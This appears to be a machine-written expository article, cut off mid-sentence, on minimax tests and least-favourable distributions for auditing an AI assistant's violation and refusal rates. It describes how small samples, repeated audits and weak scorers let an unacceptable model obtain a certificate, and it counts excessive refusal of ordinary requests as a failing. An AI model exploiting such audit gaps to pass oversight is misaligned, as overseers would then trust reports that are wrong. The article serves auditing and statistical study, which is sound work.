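# Least-favourable distributions and minimax tests for auditing an AI system against a set of acceptable behaviours

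## Testing a deployed model against a set of acceptable behaviours

In a statistical audit of an AI system, an auditor takes a sample of the system's outputs and uses it to decide whether the system's behaviour lies within limits set beforehand. These limits almost always allow one range of behaviour patterns and rule out another, and the auditor does not know which pattern is the real one. Minimax hypothesis testing, most of which was developed decades before language models, deals with this situation. The statistician finds the hardest case in each range and designs the test around that pair, so that its error rates are no worse in any other case.

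SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Illinois will require large developers to retain an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). That auditor checks compliance with the statute and the company's internal controls, which is different from measuring how often a model misbehaves.

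### An assistant and its limits

An assistant here is a program that uses a language model to answer people's messages in text. To test one, an auditor draws conversations at random from the past month's log. A scorer, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, puts each conversation into exactly one of three categories. A *violation* is a conversation in which the assistant gave help that its provider's policy forbids, such as working instructions for a weapon. A *refusal* is one in which the assistant declined the request and committed no violation. Every other conversation is *fine*.

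The *behaviour distribution* gives the probability that a scored conversation falls into each of these categories. We write it as $p = (p_{\text{fine}}, p_{\text{ref}}, p_{\text{viol}})$, where the three numbers add up to 1. An assistant with $p = (0.949, 0.050, 0.001)$ refuses one time in twenty and commits a violation one time in a thousand. These probabilities depend on the prompts and the scorer as well as the model. The same model will refuse more often if its prompts come from people trying to make it misbehave than if they come from people planning dinner, and a stricter scorer will find more violations in the same log. The auditor's conclusions about $p$ are therefore specific to the model, prompt source and scorer used.

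The auditor wants violations to be very rare and refusals to stay near 5%. "Near" needs a number, so say within one percentage point:

| Rate | Acceptable | In between | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 0.1% or less | more than 0.1%, less than 0.3% | 0.3% or more |
| Refusals | 4% to 6% | between 2% and 4%, or between 6% and 10% | 2% or less, or 10% or more |

An assistant that refuses 10% of the time is turning away many ordinary requests. A refusal rate of 2% is also worrying, because on this mix of prompts it means the assistant has stopped declining requests it should decline.

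The *acceptable set* contains the behaviour distributions that satisfy both rows of the table. The *unacceptable set* contains those that breach at least one. The *indifference zone* contains the rest, including that of an assistant with a 0.2% violation rate and a 5% refusal rate. The auditor may not much like that assistant but has decided to accept either verdict on it.

### Hypotheses, errors and the sample

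A statistical hypothesis is a claim about $p$. A *simple* hypothesis specifies one distribution, such as (0.949, 0.050, 0.001), and a *composite* hypothesis specifies a set of them. "The assistant is acceptable" and "the assistant is unacceptable" are both composite. Most of the difficulty comes from this, because a composite hypothesis does not fix the probability of the data. For example, the probability of ten violations from an acceptable assistant depends on which acceptable distribution is the true one.

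To run a test, the auditor makes one hypothesis the *null*, makes the other the *alternative*, and fixes a rule that determines which samples lead to rejection of the null. The auditor can then go wrong by rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, or by failing to reject one that is false. With composite hypotheses each of these errors has a different probability at every distribution in the set, so a cautious auditor states the worst. The *level* $\alpha$ is an upper bound on the chance of rejecting the null when any distribution in it is true. The *guaranteed power* $1-\beta$ is the smallest chance of rejecting the null over all distributions in the alternative. In symbols, with $P_p$ for probability when $p$ is the true distribution,

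$$P_p(\text{reject}) \le \alpha \ \text{ for every } p \text{ in the null}, \qquad P_q(\text{reject}) \ge 1-\beta \ \text{ for every } q \text{ in the alternative.}$$

Among all tests with a given level and sample size, a minimax test has the largest guaranteed power.

Neither number is defined until the auditor specifies how the sample arises from $p$. The usual assumption is that the observations are independent and identically distributed (*i.i.d.*), meaning that each conversation comes from the same distribution, regardless of how the others turned out. Random draws from a log of millions of conversations very nearly satisfy this assumption, but many real evaluations are more like a sample of twenty conversations from one user's afternoon, which does not. Under i.i.d. sampling the probabilities multiply, so a particular sequence with $n_{\text{fine}}$ fine conversations, $n_{\text{ref}}$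 refusals and $n_{\text{viol}}$ violations has probability $p_{\text{fine}}^{\,n_{\text{fine}}}\, p_{\text{ref}}^{\,n_{\text{ref}}}\, p_{\text{viol}}^{\,n_{\text{viol}}}$.

The *likelihood ratio* compares two simple hypotheses by dividing the probability of the observed sample under one by its probability under the other. Let $p$ be the acceptable distribution (0.949, 0.050, 0.001) and $q$ the unacceptable one (0.947, 0.050, 0.003). Then

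$$\frac{P_q(\text{sample})}{P_p(\text{sample})} = 3^{\,n_{\text{viol}}} \times \left(\frac{0.947}{0.949}\right)^{n_{\text{fine}}}.$$

Each violation triples the ratio, and each fine conversation reduces it by about 0.2%. Refusals don't change it, since both distributions give them a probability of 5%. Suppose the auditor scores 5,000 conversations, of which 250 are refusals. With five violations, the ratio is about 0.011, so the sample is about 90 times more probable under $p$. With fifteen, the ratio is about 660, so the sample is about 660 times more probable under $q$. The ratio is below 1 with nine violations and above 1 with ten.

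*Total variation distance* measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For a finite list of categories, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their category probabilities. For $p$ and $q$ it is (0.002 + 0 + 0.002)/2 = 0.002.

This distance sets a lower bound on the errors of any test. Suppose the auditor rejects $p$ whenever some event $A$ occurs. The chance of wrongly rejecting $p$ is $p(A)$ and the chance of missing $q$ is $1 - q(A)$. Their sum is $1 - (q(A) - p(A))$, which is at least 1 minus the total variation distance. For a single conversation, the two error probabilities therefore sum to at least 0.998, compared with 1 for tossing a coin and ignoring the conversation. The same inequality applies to whole samples. The distance between the distributions of samples of 5,000 conversations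 is about 0.90, so the error probabilities can sum to as little as about 0.10.

### Alarm tests and certifying tests

The auditor still has to choose the null hypothesis. In an *alarm test*, the null hypothesis is that the behaviour is acceptable, and rejecting it raises an alarm. Suppose the auditor scores 200 conversations and raises the alarm at two or more violations. An assistant with a violation rate of 0.1% sets off the alarm less than 2% of the time, so the test's level looks low enough. But an assistant with a rate of 0.3% passes 88% of the time. The auditor could truthfully report that the test found no significant evidence of unacceptable behaviour, but this result would provide very little evidence that the behaviour is acceptable.

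Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that test suites in practice often hold as few as 10 to 50 cases, chosen as the testing goes along. They stress that finding a failure disproves robustness, but passing a targeted suite does not establish it. They do prove that, in the limit of a large testing budget, a pass supports a general claim if the auditor's strategy is sure to home in on a badly served group of inputs whenever one exists. A pass is informative only to the extent that a bad model would have failed, and the 200-conversation audit lacks this kind of assurance.

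Suppose the auditor scores 5,000 conversations and raises the alarm at ten or more violations. At a violation rate of 0.1%, the false alarm probability is 3.2%. At 0.3%, the test misses 7.0% of the time, and it misses less often at higher rates because ten violations become more likely. Checking the single rate of 0.3% therefore bounds the miss probability for all higher rates (this is the simplest case of a least-favourable distribution). If the true violation rate is 0.3% or higher, the assistant passes with probability at most β = 7%, so the guaranteed power against excessive violations is 93%.

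In a *certifying test*, the null hypothesis is that the behaviour is unacceptable, and the auditor issues a certificate if the test rejects it. The level of the test directly bounds the probability of a *false certificate*, which is one issued to an assistant in the unacceptable set. If the auditor certifies at eight or fewer violations in 5,000, an assistant with a violation rate of 0.3% obtains a certificate 3.7% of the time, and an assistant with a higher rate obtains one less often.

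| Test | Conversations | Rule | Chance of passing at 0.1% violations | Chance of passing at 0.3% violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 200 | alarm at 2 or more | 98% | 88% |
| Alarm | 5,000 | alarm at 10 or more | 97% | 7.0% |
| Certifying | 5,000 | certificate at 8 or fewer | 93% | 3.7% |

Checking refusals as well has little effect on the error probabilities at this sample size. The expected number of refusals is between 200 and 300 for an acceptable assistant, and at most 100 or at least 500 for one that breaches a refusal limit. The auditor can therefore also require between 150 and 400 refusals, and will almost never wrongly withhold a certificate because of this condition. A certificate requires every condition to hold, so an assistant that breaches any one limit can be certified only if it passes the check on that limit. The chance of a false certificate is therefore still at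 most 3.7% for any assistant in the unacceptable set.

With plenty of data, the two kinds of test give nearly the same results. In the table, they disagree only at nine violations, which is too few to raise an alarm but too many to certify the assistant. They differ more when data are scarce. With 200 conversations, the alarm test passes almost every assistant, while a certifying test at the 5% level can't pass any. An assistant with a 0.3% violation rate has a 55% chance of producing no violations, so even a sample with none is too little evidence to certify an assistant.

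The 3.7% is the probability that an unacceptable assistant obtains a certificate, not the probability that a certified assistant is unacceptable. The same distinction applies to the 7% of the alarm test. If an auditor tests 1,000 assistants, all with 5% refusals, 900 might be unacceptable, with a violation rate of 0.3%, and 100 acceptable, with a rate of 0.1%. About 33 of the unacceptable assistants and 93 of the acceptable ones would then obtain certificates, so roughly a quarter of all certificates would be false even though the test had worked as specified. If the proportions were reversed, fewer than one certificate in 200 would be false. The minimax guarantee does not depend on these proportions, so it cannot give the probability that a particular certified assistant is acceptable.

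### The null hypothesis as a legal presumption

The choice between the two directions also determines who carries the burden of proof. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, propose that regulators treat the null hypothesis as a legal presumption. They describe a requirement by a function $g$ and call an algorithm $f$ compliant if $g(f) \le 0$. For the assistant, $g(f)$ could be the violation rate minus 0.001. In the alarm test, the null is $g(f) \le 0$, so the law presumes compliance and the auditor or regulator carries the burden of proof. In the certifying test, the null is $g(f) > 0$, so the law presumes non-compliance and the provider carries the burden.

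Cen and Alur's main illustration is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. By their account, the law calls for "statistically significant" audits without specifying the null hypothesis. If the null is that the employer complies, the employer does best by handing over as little historical data as it can, because weak evidence won't overturn that presumption. Under the opposite presumption, the employer has a reason to supply more. Only a rejection of the null can be statistically significant, so under a presumption of compliance, an employer whose tool is unbiased has no legitimate way to produce the significant result that the law seems to require, however much data it supplies.

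The 200-conversation audit supports Cen and Alur's point about incentives, because a provider that can keep the sample that small passes an alarm test 88% of the time at three times the permitted violation rate. But reversing the burden of proof gives providers an incentive to keep applying. If an assistant's violation rate is 0.3% and its provider may undergo twenty independent audits, each with a 3.7% chance of a false certificate, the provider has about a 53% chance of obtaining at least one. They acknowledge that repeated audits undermine the error rates of the individual audits, and leave the problem open.

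Their formulation also leaves no gap between compliance and non-compliance, which meet at $g(f) = 0$, and a minimax guarantee needs one. For a fixed number of conversations, the chance of rejection varies smoothly with the true rates, so a test that rejects at most 5% of the time at a violation rate of 0.1% will reject barely more often at 0.1001%. If 0.1001% already counts as non-compliant, the guaranteed power can be no better than the level, here 5%, however the auditor designs the test. A presumption settles which side loses when the evidence is weak, but getting a useful β as well requires somebody to declare an indifference zone, which means stating publicly which mildly bad models the audit may let through.

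Cen and Alur's ideal is the uniformly most powerful test, which has the highest power against every alternative, but they concede that it does not always exist. It does not exist for the assistant, because flagging low counts is the best way to detect too few refusals, and flagging high counts is the best way to detect too many. The minimax criterion is weaker and requires only the best worst-case performance.

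### What a minimax certificate requires

An auditor who wants to certify the assistant, with a bound on false certificates that holds over the whole unacceptable set and a useful chance of passing every acceptable model, needs the following:

- Both sets in writing, before sampling starts. That includes the categories as well as the limits. An auditor who picks the 0.3% limit after seeing the violation count has no valid level to report.
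- A gap between the sets, wide enough that the available sample can tell the two sides apart. Here it runs from 0.1% to 0.3% for violations, with a gap on each side of the acceptable range for refusals.
- A known sampling scheme. The auditor must be able to say which population of prompts the rates refer to and how each conversation came into the sample. Cen and Alur make the same point in general terms: without a model of how the evidence arises, false positive and true positive rates are not even defined. I.i.d. draws are the easiest scheme to analyse, though not the only possible one.
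- A known scorer, with known error rates. If the scorer misses a third of all violations, an assistant at 0.3% looks like one at 0.2%, and its chance of a certificate under the eight-violation rule rises from 3.7% to about 33%. A scorer that wrongly flags two in every thousand fine conversations does the opposite damage and makes an assistant at 0.1% look almost as bad as one at 0.3%.
- Enough data for the gap and the error rates in question. For the assistant, 5,000 conversations keep both errors of the certifying test below 7%, while with 200 no possible result justifies a certificate at the 5% level.

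## 1933 to 1961: From the likelihood ratio to the least-favourable distribution

An auditor who has written down both sets and chosen a sampling scheme still has to decide which samples justify a certificate. In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson found the best rule for a pair of simple hypotheses in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They wanted rules that a statistician could follow for years without being wrong too often, and did not expect a test to reveal whether any particular hypothesis is true. Among the rules with a given rate of false rejections, theirs misses the alternative least often.

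### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Let $f(x)$ be the probability of the whole sample $x$ under the null hypothesis, and $g(x)$ its probability under the alternative. A test is a function $\varphi(x)$, the probability that the auditor rejects the null after seeing $x$. Usually it is 0 or 1, but the auditor may also draw lots. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test with level $\alpha$ has the form

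$$\varphi(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g(x) > k f(x) \\ \gamma & \text{if } g(x) = k f(x) \\ 0 & \text{if } g(x) < k f(x), \end{cases}$$

where $k$ and $\gamma$ make the chance of rejecting a true null exactly $\alpha$.

It helps to think of $\alpha$ as a budget. Putting a sample $x$ into the rejection region costs $f(x)$ and buys $g(x)$ of power, so the auditor should start with the samples that have the largest ratio $g/f$ and stop when the budget runs out. The proof is short. Let $\psi$ be any other test with level $\alpha$. Where $g > kf$, $\varphi$ is 1 and $\psi$ cannot exceed it. Where $g < kf$, $\varphi$ is 0 and $\psi$ cannot be smaller. So the product $(\varphi - \psi)(g - kf)$ is never negative, and summing it over all samples gives

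$$\sum_x \varphi g - \sum_x \psi g \;\ge\; k\Big(\alpha - \sum_x \psi f\Big) \;\ge\; 0.$$

The left side is the difference in power.

To certify that the assistant's refusal rate is within its limits, the auditor tests the null hypothesis that the rate is 2% or less, or 10% or more, against an alternative of 5%. If 2% were the only rate in the null, each refusal in the sample would multiply the likelihood ratio by 2.5 and each other conversation would lower it by 3%, so the auditor should certify at high refusal counts. If 10% were the only rate, each refusal would halve the ratio, so the auditor should certify at low counts. The actual null is composite. It contains both rates and many others, so it has no single $f$ for the lemma to compare with $g$.

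Neyman and Pearson dealt with composite nulls by considering only "similar" regions, for which the chance of rejection is the same under every distribution in the null. This works for some classical problems, including Student's test of a mean, but not here. For a fixed number of conversations, the chance of a certificate is a polynomial in the refusal rate. If it equals 5% at every rate from 0 to 2%, it equals 5% at every other rate too, so a certificate would give no evidence about the refusal rate.

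### Wald's game against nature

Abraham Wald approached the problem through game theory. In his 1949 article *Statistical Decision Functions*, he proved new theorems about two-person zero-sum games and applied them to statistical decisions. His book of the same title (Wald, 1950) treats the general decision problem as such a game.

One player is the statistician, who picks a decision rule, and the other is an imaginary opponent called nature, who picks the true distribution. In an audit, suppose the auditor's loss is 1 for a false certificate and $c$ for a wrongly withheld one. The auditor tries to make the expected loss small, and nature tries to make it large. Both may randomise. Nature can draw the assistant from a list with fixed weights, and the auditor can choose at random whether to certify.

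If the auditor announces a rule first, nature can pick the assistant on which that rule does worst. If nature announces its weights first, the auditor knows how common each kind of assistant is and can tailor the rule accordingly, so this order is never worse for the auditor. Under suitable conditions, both orders lead to the same expected loss. Nature then has a set of weights, called a least-favourable distribution, that the auditor gains no advantage from knowing.

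The game is a way to find a rule with the best possible worst case, and it serves that purpose even if no opponent actually picks the assistant. It replaces a search over all rules with a search over weights, because the Neyman–Pearson lemma already gives the best rule for any given weights.

### Averaging the null hypothesis

For a composite null and a simple alternative, Lehmann and Stein (1948), in *Most Powerful Tests of Composite Hypotheses. I. Normal Distributions*, dropped the demand for similar regions and required only that the chance of rejection never exceed $\alpha$. The textbook version is Theorem 3.8.1 of Lehmann and Romano, in *Testing Statistical Hypotheses*. Write $f_\theta$ for the distributions in the null, with $\theta$ as a label (here the refusal rate), and $g$ for the alternative. The recipe has three steps:

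1. Choose weights $\Lambda$ on the values of $\theta$ in the null, and average the distributions: $h_\Lambda(x) = \int f_\theta(x)\, d\Lambda(\theta)$. With finitely many values this is an ordinary weighted sum.
2. Use the Neyman–Pearson lemma to find the most powerful level-$\alpha$ test $\varphi_\Lambda$ of $h_\Lambda$ against $g$.
3. Compute the chance that $\varphi_\Lambda$ leads to rejection at every $\theta$ in the null. The check succeeds if this chance is nowhere above $\alpha$.

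If the check succeeds, $\varphi_\Lambda$ is the most powerful level-$\alpha$ test of the whole composite null against $g$. The weights $\Lambda$ are then least favourable, meaning that no other weights give a best test with less power against $g$.

For the first claim, let $\psi$ be any test whose chance of rejection is at most $\alpha$ at every $\theta$ in the null. Its chance of rejection under the average $h_\Lambda$ is an average of those chances, so it is also at most $\alpha$. By the lemma, $\psi$ has no more power than $\varphi_\Lambda$. For the second claim, take any other weights $\Lambda'$. Since $\varphi_\Lambda$ has level $\alpha$ at every $\theta$, it also has level $\alpha$ under $h_{\Lambda'}$, so the best level-$\alpha$ test of $h_{\Lambda'}$ is at least as powerful as $\varphi_\Lambda$.

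The check also restricts where the weights can go. The chance of rejection under $h_\Lambda$ is exactly $\alpha$, and it is a weighted average of the chances at each value in the null, all of which are at most $\alpha$. All the weight must therefore sit on values where the chance is exactly $\alpha$. The theorem does not supply $\Lambda$, so the statistician has to guess it. The usual rule of thumb, given in *Lecture 14* (Mackey, Yan and Sesia, 2015), is to put the weight on the boundary of the null nearest the alternative.

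### A certificate for the refusal rate

The refusal limits have boundaries at 2% and 10%. Suppose the auditor scores 400 conversations and accepts at most a 5% chance of issuing a false certificate. The table shows the recipe's result for four choices of weights.

| Weight on 2% | Weight on 10% | Power at 5% refusals | False certificates at 2% | False certificates at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 95.4% | 5.0% | almost 100% |
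| 0% | 100% | 98.7% | almost 100% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 94.7% | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| 66% | 34% | 94.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Putting all the weight on one boundary leaves the auditor unprotected at the other. Equal weights come close, but the error rate at the lower boundary is still 6.2%, so the check fails. Moving weight towards the lower boundary, 2%, makes certificates harder to obtain at low counts. With 66% of the weight there and 34% on the upper boundary, the error rate is exactly 5% at both.

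Under the resulting rule, the auditor always certifies if the sample has 14 to 29 refusals, certifies 59% of the time at 13, and certifies 86% of the time at 30. An auditor who would rather not randomize can certify only at 14 to 29. The chance of a false certificate is then 3.3% at a refusal rate of 2% and 3.6% at 10%, and the power falls to 92.0%. Every row of the table gives an upper bound on the power of any level-5% test, even where the check fails, so no such test could have more than 2.1 percentage points more power than this simpler rule.

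The null also includes rates outside the two boundaries, such as 1% and 15%, so the auditor must check those too. Lehmann and Romano prove that for a test of this shape, the chance of a certificate has a single peak between the boundaries and falls on either side. The chance is therefore below 5% everywhere else in the null.

The weights come from the two counts at which the auditor draws lots. By the lemma, this happens only where $g = k h_\Lambda$. A count of 13 refusals is 0.887 times as probable at a rate of 5% as at 2%, and essentially impossible at 10%, so $k$ times the weight on 2% must be 0.887. A count of 30 is 0.454 times as probable at 5% as at 10%, and essentially impossible at 2%, so $k$ times the weight on 10% must be 0.454. The weights sum to 1, so $k = 0.887 + 0.454 = 1.34$, and dividing each number by $k$ gives weights of 66% and 34%. The same two numbers also give the rate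 at which power rises as the auditor tolerates more false certificates. Allowing one more percentage point of them at 2% would raise the power by about 0.89 points, while allowing one more at 10% would raise it by only about 0.45.

The distribution $h_\Lambda$ results from drawing one assistant under the least-favourable weights, with a refusal rate of either 2% or 10%, and then taking all 400 conversations from it. The number of refusals will be around 8 or around 40, whereas an acceptable assistant produces about 20. The average refusal rate under these weights is 4.7%, close to 5%, but $h_\Lambda$ differs from the distribution of 400 conversations with an assistant that refuses 4.7% of the time.

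With a single conversation this difference disappears. Weights of 62.5% on 2% and 37.5% on 10% give a 5% probability of refusal, the same as under the alternative, so one conversation provides no evidence for this certificate. Lehmann and Romano describe a similar case for normally distributed data with an unknown mean. When the test is whether the variance is larger than some value, the least-favourable weights spread the mean out just enough to give the sample mean the same distribution under both hypotheses. Only the scatter around the sample mean is then informative, so a single observation, which has no scatter, provides no evidence.

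For refusals, the same rule is best against every rate strictly between 2% and 10%, although the weights behind it change. The rule is therefore a uniformly most powerful test, the ideal that Cen and Alur had in mind. Lehmann and Romano prove that such a test exists for a wide class of one-parameter problems, and give the example of drug trials in which a manufacturer has to show that a new treatment is equivalent to the standard one. No such test exists for the refusal alarm, so swapping the hypotheses changes whether a uniformly most powerful test is available as well as who carries the burden of proof.

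### Guaranteed power when both hypotheses are sets

The acceptable range for refusals is 4% to 6%, so the alternative should be a set too. In a chapter that opens with "Tests with Guaranteed Power", Lehmann and Romano extend the recipe to this case as Theorem 8.1.1. The auditor now chooses weights $\Lambda$ on the null and weights $\Lambda'$ on the alternative, averages each side to get $h$ and $h'$, and takes the most powerful level-$\alpha$ test of $h$ against $h'$. Let $\beta_{\Lambda,\Lambda'}$ be its power against $h'$ (the book uses $\beta$ for power, not for the chance of a miss). The theorem has two conditions:

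$$\sup_{\theta \in \text{null}} P_\theta(\text{reject}) \le \alpha, \qquad \inf_{\theta \in \text{alternative}} P_\theta(\text{reject}) = \beta_{\Lambda,\Lambda'}.$$

The first condition is the old check on the level, and the second is the matching check on the power. Since $\beta_{\Lambda,\Lambda'}$ is an average of the powers at the distributions that $\Lambda'$ covers, it can equal the minimum only if $\Lambda'$ puts all its weight where the power is lowest. When both conditions hold, no other level-$\alpha$ test has a larger guaranteed power. The pair $(\Lambda, \Lambda')$ is then least favourable, meaning that no other pair of weightings leaves the best test with less power.

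The proof again uses averages. For any other test with level $\alpha$ over the whole null, the smallest power is at most the average power under $\Lambda'$. That average is at most $\beta_{\Lambda,\Lambda'}$, by the lemma applied to $h$ and $h'$. By the second condition, $\beta_{\Lambda,\Lambda'}$ is the smallest power of the auditor's test.

For refusals between 4% and 6%, putting all of $\Lambda'$ on 5% fails the second condition. The power is 94.1% at 5% and 89.9% at 6%, but only 77.9% at 4%, where the expected 16 refusals out of 400 are close to the cut-off. The least-favourable acceptable assistant is therefore the one that refuses 4% of requests. The matching weights on the null are 99% on 2% and 1% on 10%, since an assistant at 4% is rarely mistaken for one at 10%. The rule stays the same, but the auditor can guarantee a power of only 77.9%, or 73.0% without drawing lots.

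If the guaranteed power is too low, Lehmann and Romano's procedure is to increase the sample size, finding the best test for each size, until the power is high enough. Here it takes roughly 600 conversations to reach 90%. No sample size is large enough without an indifference zone.

Sometimes the alternative also needs a mixture of more than one distribution. In one of their examples, a statistician observes $n$ independent normal variables with variance 1. Under the null, every mean is zero. Under the alternative, exactly one mean has shifted by a known amount, but the statistician does not know which. The least-favourable $\Lambda'$ gives each of the $n$ possibilities the same weight, so the best test averages the $n$ likelihood ratios. By symmetry, its power is the same whichever mean has shifted, so the second condition holds.

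Lehmann and Romano say the main difficulty in applying the theorem is having to know or guess the correct pair. Symmetry can guide the guess: if swapping two distributions leaves the problem unchanged, weights that favour one of them would probably give the statistician a clue, so they are unlikely to be least favourable. The pair is even easier to find for one-sided limits, such as the one on violations, because it consists of the two rates at the edges of the indifference zone. Explicit pairs also exist for some hypotheses that contain every distribution close to a given one.

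### When a least-favourable distribution exists, and at which level

Guessing a least-favourable distribution can work only if one exists. Wald had proved existence when the parameter space is compact, which for ordinary numerical parameters means closed and bounded. Lehmann (1952), in *On the Existence of Least Favorable Distributions*, showed that a much weaker condition is enough for hypothesis tests and other problems with finitely many possible decisions.

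The conditions in Lehmann and Romano's book are that the null is a closed set of parameter values, that the probabilities vary continuously with the parameter, and that the data leave every bounded region as the parameter goes to infinity. They mention that the 1952 paper omitted the word "closed" by mistake. The refusal problem satisfies all three conditions. It would fail the first if the policy defined unacceptable behaviour as a rate strictly below 2% or strictly above 10%. The weights would then belong on 2% and 10%, which are not in the null, so the auditor could only approach them. This would make no practical difference, because the same rule would still have a worst-case level of 5%. For nulls without such regularity, Baumann's *Eine parameterfreie Theorie der ungünstigsten Verteilungen für das Testen von Hypothesen*, submitted in 1967, proved existence on both sides by treating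 the search for a test as a linear program. The proof uses a looser notion of a probability distribution, additive over finitely many events but not necessarily over infinitely many.

Even when the least-favourable distribution $\Lambda$ exists, it may depend on the level $\alpha$. Statisticians had guessed $\Lambda$ by looking for a mixture that resembles the alternative, and Reinhardt (1961) made this precise in *The Use of Least Favorable Distributions in Testing Composite Hypotheses*. If one mixture is least favourable at every level, it must be the mixture closest to the alternative in total variation distance, though the closest mixture may not be least favourable at every level. In general, a least-favourable mixture is closest to the alternative only after every mixture has been multiplied by a common factor. In the refusal example, that factor is the threshold $k$, which changes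 with the level.

Reinhardt also proved that the set of levels at which a given distribution is least favourable is closed, though it can be complicated. The weights of 66% and 34% are least favourable for all levels from about 3.6% to 5.2%. At 3.5% they become 48% and 52%, and at 1% they are 58% and 42%. Because the data are whole numbers of refusals, the weights jump whenever a cut-off moves to the next count. An auditor who tightens the level after finding $\Lambda$ therefore has to find $\Lambda$ again.

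### Computing the weights

The refusal problem has 401 possible counts, and a computer can find the best rule directly by linear programming, with one variable for each count. Richer data make such a list far too long. Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Least-Favorable Distributions and Nearly Optimal Tests via Stochastic Mirror Descent*, work with a null of $M$ distributions $f_1, \dots, f_M$ and a single alternative $g$. They search for one multiplier $\kappa_m \ge 0$ per null distribution, like the prices 0.887 and 0.454 above. The multipliers should minimise

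$$D(\kappa) = \sum_x \max\Big(g(x) - \sum_m \kappa_m f_m(x),\, 0\Big) + \alpha \sum_m \kappa_m .$$

For any $\kappa$, $D(\kappa)$ is an upper bound on the power of every level-$\alpha$ test, and its minimum equals the power of the best one. Dividing the minimising multipliers by their sum gives the least-favourable distribution. The function is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The search can be restricted to a bounded region because the multipliers never need to sum to more than $1/\alpha$.

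The method, stochastic mirror descent, starts with equal multipliers and updates them in rounds. In each round, it draws one simulated sample from each null distribution and applies the current test, which rejects when $g(x) > \sum_m \kappa_m f_m(x)$. It then multiplies $\kappa_m$ by $e^{\eta(1-\alpha)}$ if the test rejected the sample from $f_m$ and by $e^{-\eta\alpha}$ if it did not, where $\eta$ is a small step size. If the multipliers sum to more than $1/\alpha$, it scales them all down. A null distribution gains weight if the test rejects its samples more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the time, and loses weight if the test rejects them less often. Added weight makes the test reject samples from that distribution less often. The method returns the average of the multipliers over all rounds.

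Aradillas Fernández and colleagues prove how long this takes. For $\alpha < 1/2$ and $M > e/\alpha$, let the number of rounds be

$$T = \left\lceil \frac{4(1-\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 \epsilon^2} \ln M \right\rceil .$$

With $N$ simulated samples per null distribution in each round, and for any $\Omega > 0$, $D$ at the averaged multipliers is within

$$\left(1 + \frac{2\Omega}{(1-\alpha)\sqrt{N \ln M}}\right)\epsilon$$

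of its minimum, with probability at least $1 - e^{-\Omega^2}$. For $\alpha = 10\%$, $M = 200$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is an error of at most 0.25 with 90% probability when $N = 1$, and 0.15 when $N = 10$. Because of the logarithm, going from 200 null distributions to 40,000 only doubles the number of rounds, although each round then needs 200 times as many samples. Accuracy is much more expensive. An error of 0.1 is ten percentage points of power, and cutting it to one point takes a hundred times as many rounds. At the 5% level with $M = 200$, that means about 77 million.

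The method did far better than its guarantee in their test case, where the answer is known. The data were one normal observation with variance 1, the null was a grid of 200 means from −5 to 0, and the alternative was a mean of 2. The best test at the 10% level has a power of 76.38%, and the least-favourable distribution puts all its weight on a mean of 0. After 171,666 rounds, which took just under five minutes on a laptop, most of the computed weight was near 0 and $D$ was 77.97%, within 1.6 points of the optimum. With 1,000 samples per round instead of one, the run took about ten hours. Their update is a slight variation on one that Elliott, Müller and Watson published in 2015 without proving how well it performs.

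An approximate $\Lambda$ may not give a valid test, because the search does not enforce the level exactly. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues get a provable result by averaging the tests from all the rounds. An auditor can apply this averaged test by picking a round at random and using its test. In the example, it had a level of 10.22% instead of 10%, and a power of 76.98%. Their bound on the excess level includes a term that is known only after the run and is not guaranteed to be small. An auditor who states a limit on false certificates should therefore aim for a level slightly below that limit, then measure the level of the finished test separately. The auditor also has to check distributions between the $M$ listed ones, since the guarantee does not cover them.

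A composite alternative is harder to handle. The auditor can choose weights on it beforehand and average, but the resulting test maximises average power, and its power may fall below $\alpha$ at some acceptable distributions. Constraints can prevent this, but the proofs then carry over only if the auditor knows a suitable bound on the multipliers in advance. The auditor can instead solve Wald's game numerically, letting nature choose distributions from both hypotheses. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues point out that this fixes the cost $c$ instead of the level, so the auditor has to solve the game again for different values of $c$ until the test has the desired level.

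## 1965 to 1973: Testing when the distributions are known only approximately

A computer search for least-favourable weights has to start from a list of distributions, and the weights it finds can change when the auditor changes the level. For some hypotheses, no search is needed, because one distribution from each side forms the hardest pair to tell apart at every level and sample size, and a short formula gives both. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, found the first pairs of this kind while working on the problem that a single bad observation can overturn a likelihood-ratio test.

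The likelihood ratio of a sample is a product with one factor for each observation. A single factor that is nearly zero or extremely large determines the result almost regardless of the others. Huber limited every factor to a fixed range and proved that the resulting test is minimax for two kinds of hypothesis.

### A fraction of the data from anywhere

Suppose earlier audits have given the auditor a good idea of what a typical acceptable assistant and a typical unacceptable one look like. In the order fine, refusal, violation, these *nominal* distributions are

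$$p_0 = (0.95,\ 0.049,\ 0.001), \qquad p_1 = (0.90,\ 0.07,\ 0.03).$$

Each violation multiplies the likelihood ratio against the assistant by 30, each refusal multiplies it by 1.43, and each fine conversation multiplies it by 0.947. A sample of 94 fine conversations, five refusals and one violation gives a ratio of 1.1, so the evidence is about evenly balanced. But if the one violation is a fine conversation that the logging software garbled, the ratio should have been 0.035, which is strong evidence that the assistant is acceptable.

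Huber replaced each nominal distribution with a neighbourhood. In the *contamination* neighbourhood of $p_0$, an observation follows $p_0$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and comes from some other distribution $h$ with probability $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{P}_0 = \{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_0 + \varepsilon h : h \text{ any distribution}\},$$

and likewise $\mathcal{P}_1$ around $p_1$. The auditor knows $\varepsilon$ but nothing about $h$. The least-favourable pair is

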